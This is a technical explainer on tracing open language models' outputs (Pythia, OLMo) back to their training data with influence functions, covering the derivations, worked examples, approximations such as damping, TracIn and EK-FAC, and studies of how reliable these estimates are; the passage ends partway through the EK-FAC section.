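# Tracing the outputs of open language models to their training data with influence functions

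## Open language models and their training records

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples made a machine-learning model behave as it does. An attribution method scores each training example by its contribution to one chosen behaviour, such as a sentence the model has produced. Influence functions, one family of these methods, estimate how the behaviour would differ if an example had been given less weight in training or left out. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for attribution, lists uses of attribution including studying memorisation, finding the cause of an unwanted output and selecting better training sets.

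Tracing a language model's outputs to its training data requires the text it was trained on, which most developers do not publish. Outside researchers therefore rely on a few models whose developers have published it, mainly Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

### How a language model trains

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the millions or billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. The next-token loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss on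 a whole text is the sum or the average over its tokens.

Training lowers this loss in small moves. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. An optimiser step takes a batch of training examples, computes the gradient of their loss and shifts the parameters the opposite way. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, write the simplest version of the step in a form equivalent to

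$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_k; \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters before step $t$, $x_1$ to $x_N$ for the examples in the batch, $\ell$ for the loss, $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ for its gradient, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. Attribution is conceivable because the update is a sum to which each example contributes its own term. The terms still depend on one another, because each gradient depends on $\theta_t$, which depends on every earlier batch. Real training runs mostly use optimisers such as Adam, which also carry information from past batches into the current step, so Nishida and colleagues treat the plain formula as an approximation.

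A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at some step of training. A random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. It determines the parameters' initial values and how the data is shuffled, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a very large and general body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later phase on narrower material, such as instructions paired with good answers. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

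### Open weights and open data

"Open" language models differ in how much their developers disclose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts models into three groups. Closed models are available only through the developer's interface, open-weight models come with their parameters (weights), and open-source models also come with their training data and code. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them, but their pretraining text is private. Some releases fall between open-weight and open-source. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on Ai2's first model, mentions one developer that described the make-up of its data without releasing it and another that released part of its data.

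A model's weights alone are close to useless for attribution, though they are enough for many other purposes. Without a record of the training data, there is no list of candidate texts to score. Researchers could score another corpus instead, but a high score for a text the model was not trained on explains nothing about the model.

A researcher who knows the order of the training data can tell at which step a text was used. With a checkpoint from about that step, the researcher can compute how the text changed the model's parameters at the time. The same text might change the finished model quite differently. Some attribution methods follow the course of training and cannot run without intermediate checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues point out that, for Llama and Qwen, these methods work only on fine-tuning, where users can save their own checkpoints.

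### Pythia

EleutherAI built the Pythia models for research on training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents two models at each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and the other on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents. Every model trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is about 2.1 million tokens per step and just under 300 billion in total. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: the untrained starting point, ten from the first 512 steps, and one from every thousandth step.

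Within each set of eight, all models trained on the same batches in the same order. At step 50,000, the 70-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models in a set have therefore seen the same text and differ mainly in size. EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs the batch used at any training step.

The Pile contains 334 billion tokens under Pythia's tokeniser, but training stops after 300 billion, so some documents are never used. A search of the Pile can therefore turn up a text that the model never trained on, which is why Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to work from the reconstructed batches. The deduplicated copy contains only 207 billion tokens, so training goes through it about one and a half times and uses nearly half the material twice.

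Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) assembled the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of mostly English text, from 22 sources. Some of the repetition in it is deliberate. They gave more weight to sources they thought better, so one pass over the Pile goes through Wikipedia three times. With this weighting, filtered web pages make up 18% of the Pile, biomedical papers 14% and one collection of books 12%. The rest includes computer code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and emails from the Enron corporation.

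Attribution studies on Pythia can treat each training sequence as one "training example", as Nishida and colleagues do. The training software makes these sequences by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into equal lengths. By a rough calculation from the Pile's size, a sequence holds about 8 kilobytes of text. Seven Wikipedia articles of the Pile's average length would fit in one sequence, while an average book from the largest book collection spans more than sixty. A high score for a sequence may therefore come from one short article among several unrelated ones.

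Because the record is complete, researchers can also repeat part of the training from a checkpoint with altered data. Biderman and colleagues did this with four of the deduplicated models. They repeated the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of training, on the same batches, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model ties occupations to the stereotypical pronoun, the retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers than the originals, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model shifted to an anti-stereotypical bias. Nothing else had changed, so the pronouns must have caused the difference. Retraining directly measures the effect of data, which attribution scores can only estimate. But this edit ran through billions of tokens. A single document would have a far smaller effect, and retraining for each one would take too much compute. Biderman and colleagues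 suggested using Pythia's record for influence functions but did not do so themselves.

A small effect also has to stand out from chance. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the training of five small models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. The 45 new runs bring the total to ten per size and come with some 7,000 checkpoints. Accuracy on standard tests hardly depended on the seed, apart from two runs of the 410-million-parameter model that went wrong during training. But on two sets of science questions that these models answer better than chance, runs with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Attribution is meant to explain individual answers, and many of those would apparently have been different under another seed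 with much the same data. The seed also changes the training sequences, because the software shuffles documents before it packs them, so a sequence from one run usually has no exact match in another.

Pythia performs far worse than current models and was never meant to be state of the art. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* observes that its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects, and handles no more than 2,048 tokens at a time. Researchers keep using Pythia because its training record is complete and its small models take little compute to run. Findings about Pythia may not hold for much more capable models, which is the main reason to repeat the work on OLMo.

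### OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Dolma 3

Ai2's models are larger and trained on far more text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 2, whose 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter models were trained on 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion tokens in total, respectively. Even the smallest total is more than thirteen times Pythia's. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which has 7 and 32 billion parameter models. Ai2 released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for both generations.

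Training now runs in stages. Midtraining follows the main stage and is shorter, using selected text, some of it machine-written. Olmo 3 adds a third stage on long documents.

| Model | Main stage (tokens) | Later stages of pretraining (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.90 trillion | three runs of 50 billion, averaged |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | three runs of 100 billion and one of 300 billion, averaged |
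| OLMo 2 32B | 6.06 trillion | three runs of 100 billion and one of 300 billion, averaged |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion midtraining, 50 billion long documents |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | two midtraining runs of 100 billion, merged; 100 billion long documents |

The OLMo 2 team repeated midtraining with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting parameters. The finished model is therefore not the endpoint of any single run, and the formula for an optimiser step does not describe how it was produced. A method that retraces training step by step has to account for several runs and the averaging, whereas for a Pythia model it only has to follow one run.

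Olmo 3's training text comes from Dolma 3, a collection Ai2 prepared for it. The main stage uses a mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopaedia text, drawn from a pool of more than 9 trillion. Ai2 repeated the highest-rated web pages up to seven times and dropped many of the lowest-rated ones. Both the pool and the mix are public, but only the mix is a record of what the model trained on. Midtraining adds text that restates earlier material, including 3 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers made from Wikipedia. Olmo 3 could therefore have learned a fact from a Wikipedia article, from a synthetic question based on that article, or from both.

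Olmo 3's open training record is also long. The checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) run to the last step of its main training stage, step 1,413,814, about ten times as many steps as in a Pythia run. The best Olmo 3 models also do well on tests where Pythia models do poorly. After fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter "Think" model answers 86% of MMLU questions correctly. Ettinger and colleagues present the ability to trace such a model's reasoning back to its training data as a main advantage over open-weight rivals.

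OLMo long lacked a range of small models trained with one recipe. Ai2 filled this gap on 30 November 2026 with Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The models were trained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens in the main stage, and the release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight processors, so a laboratory with a small budget could retrain it without some of the data and see what changes.

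### Which texts made the model write this?

Suppose a Pythia model completes "The capital of Burkina Faso is" with "Ouagadougou". The model was trained on about 146 million sequences, all of which can be inspected with EleutherAI's tool. Some contain an encyclopaedia entry that states the fact. Others contain news reports or medical papers that have an Ouagadougou dateline or address but never mention that the city is a capital. Still others contain nothing about Burkina Faso but many sentences about the capitals of other countries, from which the model may have learned that a city's name comes next.

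A keyword search would find the encyclopaedia entry at once, but because it only matches words, it would do so even if the model had never trained on the entry or had already learned the fact elsewhere. A text made the model answer "Ouagadougou" if training without that text would have given the answer a lower probability. The straightforward test is to leave the text out, train again and compare. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and the comparison would cover only one text out of a great many. Influence functions estimate the result without the second run. How far can such estimates be trusted to find which of the 146 million sequences made the model write "Ouagadougou"?

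## What influence means: the effect of removing one training example

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in a model's behaviour when someone removes the example and trains again on the rest. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a method for estimating this effect from statistics and applied it to machine learning. Their setting is simpler than pretraining. It has a fixed set of $n$ examples and a model whose parameters minimise the average loss:

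$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i;\theta)$$

Without example $x$, the minimum lies at other parameters, $\theta^*_{-x}$. The behaviour to be explained is the query, and $q(\theta)$ stands for the loss on it. The leave-one-out effect is then

$$q(\theta^*_{-x}) - q(\theta^*)$$

If this number is positive, removing $x$ makes the query less likely, so $x$ helped to produce it. Measuring the effect of every sequence on a Pythia model would take 146 million more training runs.

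### From removal to a derivative

An example is either in the data or not, whereas calculus needs a quantity that varies smoothly. Influence functions therefore treat the example's weight as adjustable and ask how fast the result changes as the weight does. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how badly a few odd observations can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimate as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studied its first derivative. Ronchetti, in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, gives Hampel's definition as

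$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\Delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of the data, $T(F)$ is the estimate computed from it, and $\Delta_x$ is a distribution with all its weight at $x$. The textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method* shows that, for the mean, the derivative is $x$ minus the mean. This derivative is unbounded, so a single observation far enough out can move the mean by any amount.

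Koh and Liang apply the same idea to a model's parameters. They give example $x$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(x;\theta)$ and ends at slightly different parameters $\theta_\varepsilon$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, which gives

$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

For a small $\varepsilon$, the new parameters lie close to the old ones. Writing $\Delta=\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*$ for the difference and expanding both gradients around $\theta^*$ gives

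$$\nabla R(\theta^*)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta^*)+\big[H+\varepsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(x;\theta^*)\big]\Delta\approx 0$$

The Hessian $H=\nabla^2R(\theta^*)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. The first term is zero because $\theta^*$ is a minimum. The product of $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$ is tiny compared with the other terms, so Koh and Liang drop it. What remains is

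$$\Delta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(x;\theta^*)$$

Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average loss, so removing $x$ means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. The parameters then move by about $\tfrac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(x;\theta^*)$. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the query's loss gives the predicted change in the query:

$$q(\theta^*_{-x})-q(\theta^*)\approx\frac1n\,\mathcal I(x,q),\qquad \mathcal I(x,q)=\nabla q(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta^*)$$

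The number $\mathcal I(x,q)$ is the influence score. Its last factor, the example's gradient, measures how strongly the example pulls on each parameter. A text that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, so it has hardly any influence. The query's gradient measures how changing each parameter would affect the query. The inverse Hessian between them converts the example's gradient into a change in the parameters. This change is small in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters there would raise the loss on the other examples, but even a small gradient can produce a large change where the loss is nearly flat.

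Koh and Liang used a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s to show why the middle factor, the inverse Hessian, matters. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7. With the full formula, many of those training images turned out to make the test image harder to recognise.

### Signs and scales

With the formula above, a positive score means that the example makes the query more likely, and all scores below follow that convention. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Under the Influence*, and point out that Koh and Liang's original score has the opposite sign because it gives the change in the query's loss when an example gains weight. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) also give helpful examples negative scores, and they use the Hessian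 of the total loss instead of the average loss, which makes every score $n$ times smaller. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives helpful examples positive scores but rescales each query's scores to a common spread. Raw scores from different papers therefore cannot be compared without first checking how each paper defines them.

One of Koh and Liang's cases shows why the sign of an influence score is useful. They took data on 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving three who had been readmitted to hospital and one who had not. They then trained a model to predict readmission, and it misclassified many children. For one of these errors, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The child who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive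 score for the correct answer, and the other three had strongly negative ones. The model's coefficients alone would not have revealed the problem, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child.

### What can serve as a query

The derivation uses only the query's gradient, so the query can be any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters. For a language model, it is usually the loss on an answer given its prompt, which is the answer's negative log-probability. In the Ouagadougou example, the query is the probability of the city's name after "The capital of Burkina Faso is". The loss excludes the prompt's tokens because the scores would otherwise partly reflect influence on the probability the model gives the prompt.

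An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and gradients add, so the influence on an answer is the sum of the influences on its tokens. Researchers can also use a single token as the query, as Lee and colleagues do, or the average loss on a benchmark's correct answers. The score for that average loss is the average of the scores for the individual questions. The share of questions answered correctly can't serve as a query because it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

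A high influence score for one answer doesn't show what the example taught the model. If a text about other capitals taught the model only to expect a city's name, it would raise the probability of both "Ouagadougou" and "Bamako", the capital of Mali. Using the difference between the two log-probabilities as the query cancels this shared effect. Sindlinger and colleagues use such contrasts for grammar, for instance by subtracting an example's influence on "The boy hurt herself" from its influence on "The boy hurt himself". They also cite work by Kowal and colleagues (2026) in which the plain loss retrieved training examples about general concepts in the query, while a query built around the specific trait recovered that trait more directly. The choice of query can therefore change which texts rank highest, even with the same model and method.

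### A worked example: the mean of three numbers

The smallest model that illustrates this has one parameter, $\theta$, which estimates the mean of the data 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on an example $x$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, training ends at $\theta^*=3$. At that point, the gradient of the loss on $x$ is $\theta^*-x$, and the Hessian is 1.

Removing the 6 leaves 1 and 2, whose mean is 1.5. The influence formula predicts a shift of $\tfrac13\times(3-6)=-1$, which would put the estimate at 2. If the query is the loss on a new observation of 2, removing the 6 actually lowers this loss from 0.5 to 0.125, a change of −0.375. The query's gradient at $\theta^*=3$ is 1, so the first-order prediction is a change of −1, which is impossible because it would make a squared error negative.

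| Example removed | New mean | Influence score | Predicted change in the query's loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | +0.667 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1 | +0.333 | +0.625 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −3 | −1 | −0.375 |

The formula gets every sign right and ranks the examples correctly from most helpful to most harmful. But it gets the sizes wrong, giving the largest effect to the 6, which actually has the smallest. The scores also add up to zero, as they always do at a minimum of the training loss, because the gradients of all training examples cancel there. So unless every score is zero, some examples must be harmful for the query.

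Two approximations cause the errors. The first ignores how removing an example changes the Hessian. With two of the three examples left, the curvature falls from 1 to 2/3, and dividing the predicted shift of −1 by 2/3 gives the true shift of −1.5. The second treats the query's loss as linear in $\theta$, although the loss flattens out at $\theta=2$ and rises again below that point.

Both errors fade as the dataset grows. For $n$ numbers, the true and predicted shifts are

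$$\frac{\theta^*-x}{n-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\theta^*-x}{n}$$

The true and predicted shifts differ by $(\theta^*-x)/\big(n(n-1)\big)$, which is $1/n$ of the true shift. With a hundred copies of each number, the mean is still 3, and removing a single 6 moves it by −0.01003, while the formula predicts −0.01. The query's loss changes by −0.00998, and the formula again predicts −0.01. By this measure, the error should be negligible for a corpus of 146 million sequences, but a language model differs from a mean in other ways.

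### Four premises that language models break

The derivation assumes that training has converged to a point where the average gradient is zero. Language model training stops after a set number of tokens, so the term $\nabla R(\theta^*)$ is not zero, and further training would change the model even without removing an example. OLMo 2's final parameters are even further from meeting this assumption, because they are an average of the parameters from several runs.

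It also assumes a unique minimum, so that "the parameters without $x$" refers to one set of parameters. But a neural network can end training with different parameters depending on where it starts. Many sets of parameters compute the same function, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the output. Others compute quite different functions that fit the data about equally well.

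The third premise is that the Hessian has an inverse. If the parameters can move in some direction without changing the loss, the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula divides by zero. Away from a minimum, the curvature in some directions can be negative, and the formula would then treat a maximum along those directions as a minimum.

Finally, the change in weight has to be small. Removing one sequence among 146 million is a small change, so this premise is the safest of the four for single examples. It fails when we ask what would happen without thousands of texts that all contain the same fact, because adding up their separate scores ignores that each text matters more once the others are gone.

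### How fragile the estimates are

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the effects of retraining on image classifiers and other small networks. To save time, they mostly retrained from the finished parameters rather than from scratch. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature to the loss, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening a hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower correlations.

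Larger networks gave mixed results. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the hardest test image was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. In the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, most networks had higher correlations than on digits. Weight decay does not always help, since three of the five networks that Basu and colleagues trained with and without it on CIFAR-10 had higher correlations without it.

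On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both images tested. The retraining itself was suspect, because two more passes over the full data, with nothing removed, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of removing groups of examples, which is larger and so easier to detect. But the formula assumes a small change, so it is less likely to match the measured effect as the groups get larger.

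### Damping and the question it answers

The standard repair for a Hessian without an inverse is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every entry on its diagonal. Directions with zero curvature then have curvature $\lambda$, and the formula no longer divides by zero. In practice, researchers usually also replace the Hessian with a close relative that never has negative curvature, the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$. The score becomes

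$$\nabla q(\theta^s)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta^s)$$

where $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters at which training actually stopped and $I$ for the identity matrix.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that these repairs change what the score estimates. They divide the gap between influence and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. The first arises because influence describes a model that continues from its trained parameters, while retraining starts over. The second comes from damping, and the third from stopping before convergence. The last two are ordinary errors, which come from the straight-line approximation and from the shortcuts for inverting a huge matrix. In every network they tested, including a two-layer language model, the first three parts outweighed the two errors.

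They then wrote down a training problem that the damped formula does approximate. Start from the finished model and find the parameters that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\varepsilon\,\ell(x;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

with $\varepsilon=1/n$. Here $f(\theta,x_i)$ stands for the model's outputs on example $x_i$. The first term penalises any change in those outputs. Its measure of change, $D_i$, is the Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss exceeds its own straight-line approximation at the old outputs. For a language model, this term has the same effect as training on the model's own predicted probabilities in place of the words that actually came next. The finished model is already optimal for that task, even if its training stopped early. The second term rewards the model for predicting $x$ worse,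 and the third keeps the parameters near their present values.

Bae and colleagues call the solution, as a function of $\varepsilon$, the proximal Bregman response function. It is used to ask how the query would change if the model unlearned $x$ a little while keeping its other predictions and its parameters as close as possible to their current values. This question does not involve a model that never saw $x$.

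With damping of $\lambda=1$, the influence formula puts the mean without the 6 at 2.5. The exact solution of the new problem is 2.4, and retraining gives 1.5. The damped formula therefore estimates the proximal response well but retraining poorly. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes damped influence as exact for the proximal response. That is true of the rate of change at $\varepsilon=0$, but a full step still has an error from the straight-line approximation, which here is the 0.1 between 2.5 and 2.4.

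Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They removed 20 randomly chosen images, one at a time, from a training set of handwritten digits and correlated the influence estimates with three kinds of measured change in the test loss.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
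| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The two sets of experiments disagree on some points. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished parameters gave similar results, whereas Bae and colleagues count the difference in starting point among the main causes of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues also did not see a strong effect of depth. Their main result still explains how influence scores can fail a retraining test even when they are calculated correctly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted both the damped Gauss–Newton formula and this interpretation of it for large language models.

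The change of question matters more for some uses than for others. Bae and colleagues argue that finding mislabelled examples, for instance, does not require exact leave-one-out effects, and their experiments support this. The change matters more for the sentence about Ouagadougou. A high score shows that the finished model's fit to a text supports the answer, but not whether the model would have learned the answer without that text, because it might have picked up the fact from another source later in training.

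### Retraining as a random draw

Even exact retraining does not give a single right answer, because a new seed alone can change what a model answers, as the repeated Pythia runs showed. Removing an example and retraining once therefore measures the example's effect plus the luck of the new run. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose to build this luck into the definition. Training on a dataset $\mathcal D$ draws a model at random, so the query's loss has a probability distribution across runs, $P_{\mathcal D}$. The distributional influence of $x$ is the difference between two such distributions:

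$$\mathrm{DistInf}(x)=\Delta\big(P_{\mathcal D},\,P_{\mathcal D\setminus x}\big)$$

The function $\Delta$ can compare the means of the two distributions, which gives the average leave-one-out effect. It can also compare their variances, or measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other (the Wasserstein distance). These measures can rank training examples differently. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point changed the average prediction most, but removing a different point changed the distribution most. Removing the second point moved the average only modestly but spread the predictions of different runs far apart.

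On this view, poor agreement with a single retraining run need not count against influence functions, because removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution so slightly that it takes many runs to detect. Suppose the standard deviation of the query's loss across runs is 100 times the effect of the example. The difference in means would reach twice its standard error only after about 80,000 independent runs with the example and as many without it. This defence also makes a score impossible to refute when checking it would take more runs than anyone can do. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested common attribution methods on models small enough to retrain many times, and found that they approximated the leave-one-out distribution well.

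The influence formula can also be derived without assuming a unique minimum. The derivation starts from unrolling, which computes influence by differentiating through the training steps actually taken. If a run is long, its learning rate shrinks suitably and it settles in a local minimum, the unrolled result approaches the influence formula for that minimum. The result may also include a part along flat directions, which depends on the history of the run and is missing from the formula. In a regression on the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the missing part hardly affected the queries. The proof still requires training to settle in a minimum, so it does not cover a language model whose training stops at a fixed number of tokens.

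The distributional definition changes the question again, from why one particular model wrote a sentence to why models trained this way tend to write it. For the largest Pythia models, outsiders have only one run on each version of the data. The small models have ten seeds per size, which is enough to average scores across runs, but only by document, not by training sequence.

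## How influence is estimated in a large model

The influence formula combines two gradients with an inverse Hessian. In a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10^18 entries, too many to store, let alone invert. The simplest practical methods ignore the Hessian and compare gradients at one or more checkpoints. EK-FAC and TrackStar approximate the Hessian at a single checkpoint. SOURCE approximates how a training example's effect carries through the later steps of training, and MAGIC computes this exactly. Researchers can also avoid the Hessian by changing the parameters at random or by training the model on the output they want to explain.

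### Gradient similarity and TracIn

The crudest estimate replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product:

$$\nabla q(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta)$$

It is positive if a small training step on $x$ would also lower the query's loss. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a paper on an attribution library, write out what this compares in a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Let $a_t$ be the layer's input at token $t$ of the training text and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. With primes for the query, the layer contributes

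$$\sum_t\sum_s\,(a_t\cdot a'_s)\,(g_t\cdot g'_s)$$

A pair of tokens adds a lot to the score if the layer's inputs are similar at both tokens and the loss pushes its outputs in similar directions. An encyclopaedia entry on Burkina Faso would therefore score highly for "Ouagadougou" if the model's internal state and prediction error just before the city's name were similar in both texts.

Some training texts have such large gradients that they rank near the top for almost every query. A common remedy is to divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives their cosine similarity.

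Both versions look at a single checkpoint. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows the whole run. Suppose that training uses one example at a time. Each step changes the query's loss, and TracIn credits that change to the example used in the step. The credits of all examples then add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training. If the steps are small, the credit is close to the learning rate times the dot product of the gradients, so

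$$\mathrm{TracIn}(x,q)=\sum_{t:\,x\text{ used at step }t}\eta_t\,\nabla q(\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell(x;\theta_t)$$

If the optimiser averages over a batch of $b$ examples, each term also has a factor of $1/b$. In a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between this approximation and the actual change in loss at each step.

Computing the sum requires the parameters at every step at which the model used $x$. The practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints instead:

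$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(x,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla q(\theta_{t_i})^{\top}\nabla\ell(x;\theta_{t_i})$$

This sum needs only the checkpoints and their learning rates. It assumes plain gradient descent, a constant learning rate between checkpoints, and one use of every example in each interval. The last assumption suits image classifiers trained for hundreds of passes over their data, but a Pythia model trained on the full Pile uses each sequence at most once. The sum therefore includes checkpoints from before the model was trained on the sequence. Pruthi and colleagues give another interpretation that still holds, in which the score estimates the effect the example would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint. Since Pythia's batches are public, a researcher can also find the step at which the model used a sequence and compute only the term from the next checkpoint, at most 1,000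 steps later.

TracInCP, the checkpoint version, has one advantage over the original TracIn. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that it gives two identical examples the same score, while TracIn almost always gives them different scores because training used them at different moments. But *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that many researchers use only the last checkpoint to save work. This reduces the sum back to the plain dot product. On the digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened.

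TracIn also measures something different from leave-one-out retraining. If a corpus holds ten copies of a text, the leave-one-out effect of each may be near zero because the other nine remain, but TracIn divides the credit among all ten. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, which is fair if the aim is to find the training examples from which the model could have learned a fact. For predicting how the model would behave without a text, TracIn has a serious weakness, because it ignores how later training steps alter the change that the text caused.

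### EK-FAC: the curvature of one layer at a time

Before EK-FAC, researchers mostly approximated the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient by an iterative method called LiSSA. It starts from the gradient $v$ and repeats

$$r_j=v+\big(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde G$ is the curvature on a small batch and $\alpha$ a scaling constant. Each repetition costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and an accurate answer can take thousands. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Grosse, Bae and colleagues, instead builds an approximation of the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian once per model, in a form that is easy to invert.

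The approximation uses the structure of a linear layer. If the layer has $M$ inputs $a$ and $P$ outputs, the gradient of its weights at one token is the product $g\,a^{\top}$, a matrix with $P$ rows and $M$ columns. Written as one long column, this is the Kronecker product $a\otimes g$, which multiplies each entry of $a$ by the whole of $g$. The layer's curvature is the average of this column times its own transpose:

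$$G_{\text{layer}}=\mathbb E\big[aa^{\top}\otimes gg^{\top}\big]\approx\mathbb E\big[aa^{\top}\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[gg^{\top}\big]=A\otimes S$$

Estimating the Gauss–Newton Hessian requires gradients $g$ computed using next tokens sampled from the model's predictions, rather than the actual next tokens in the text.

The approximate equality, known as K-FAC, treats a layer's inputs as independent of its output gradients. It also treats different layers as independent, so it ignores how a change in one layer alters the curvature in another. Under these assumptions, the inverse is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. Applying it to a gradient, arranged as a matrix $V$ with $P$ rows and $M$ columns, takes two small matrix multiplications, $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

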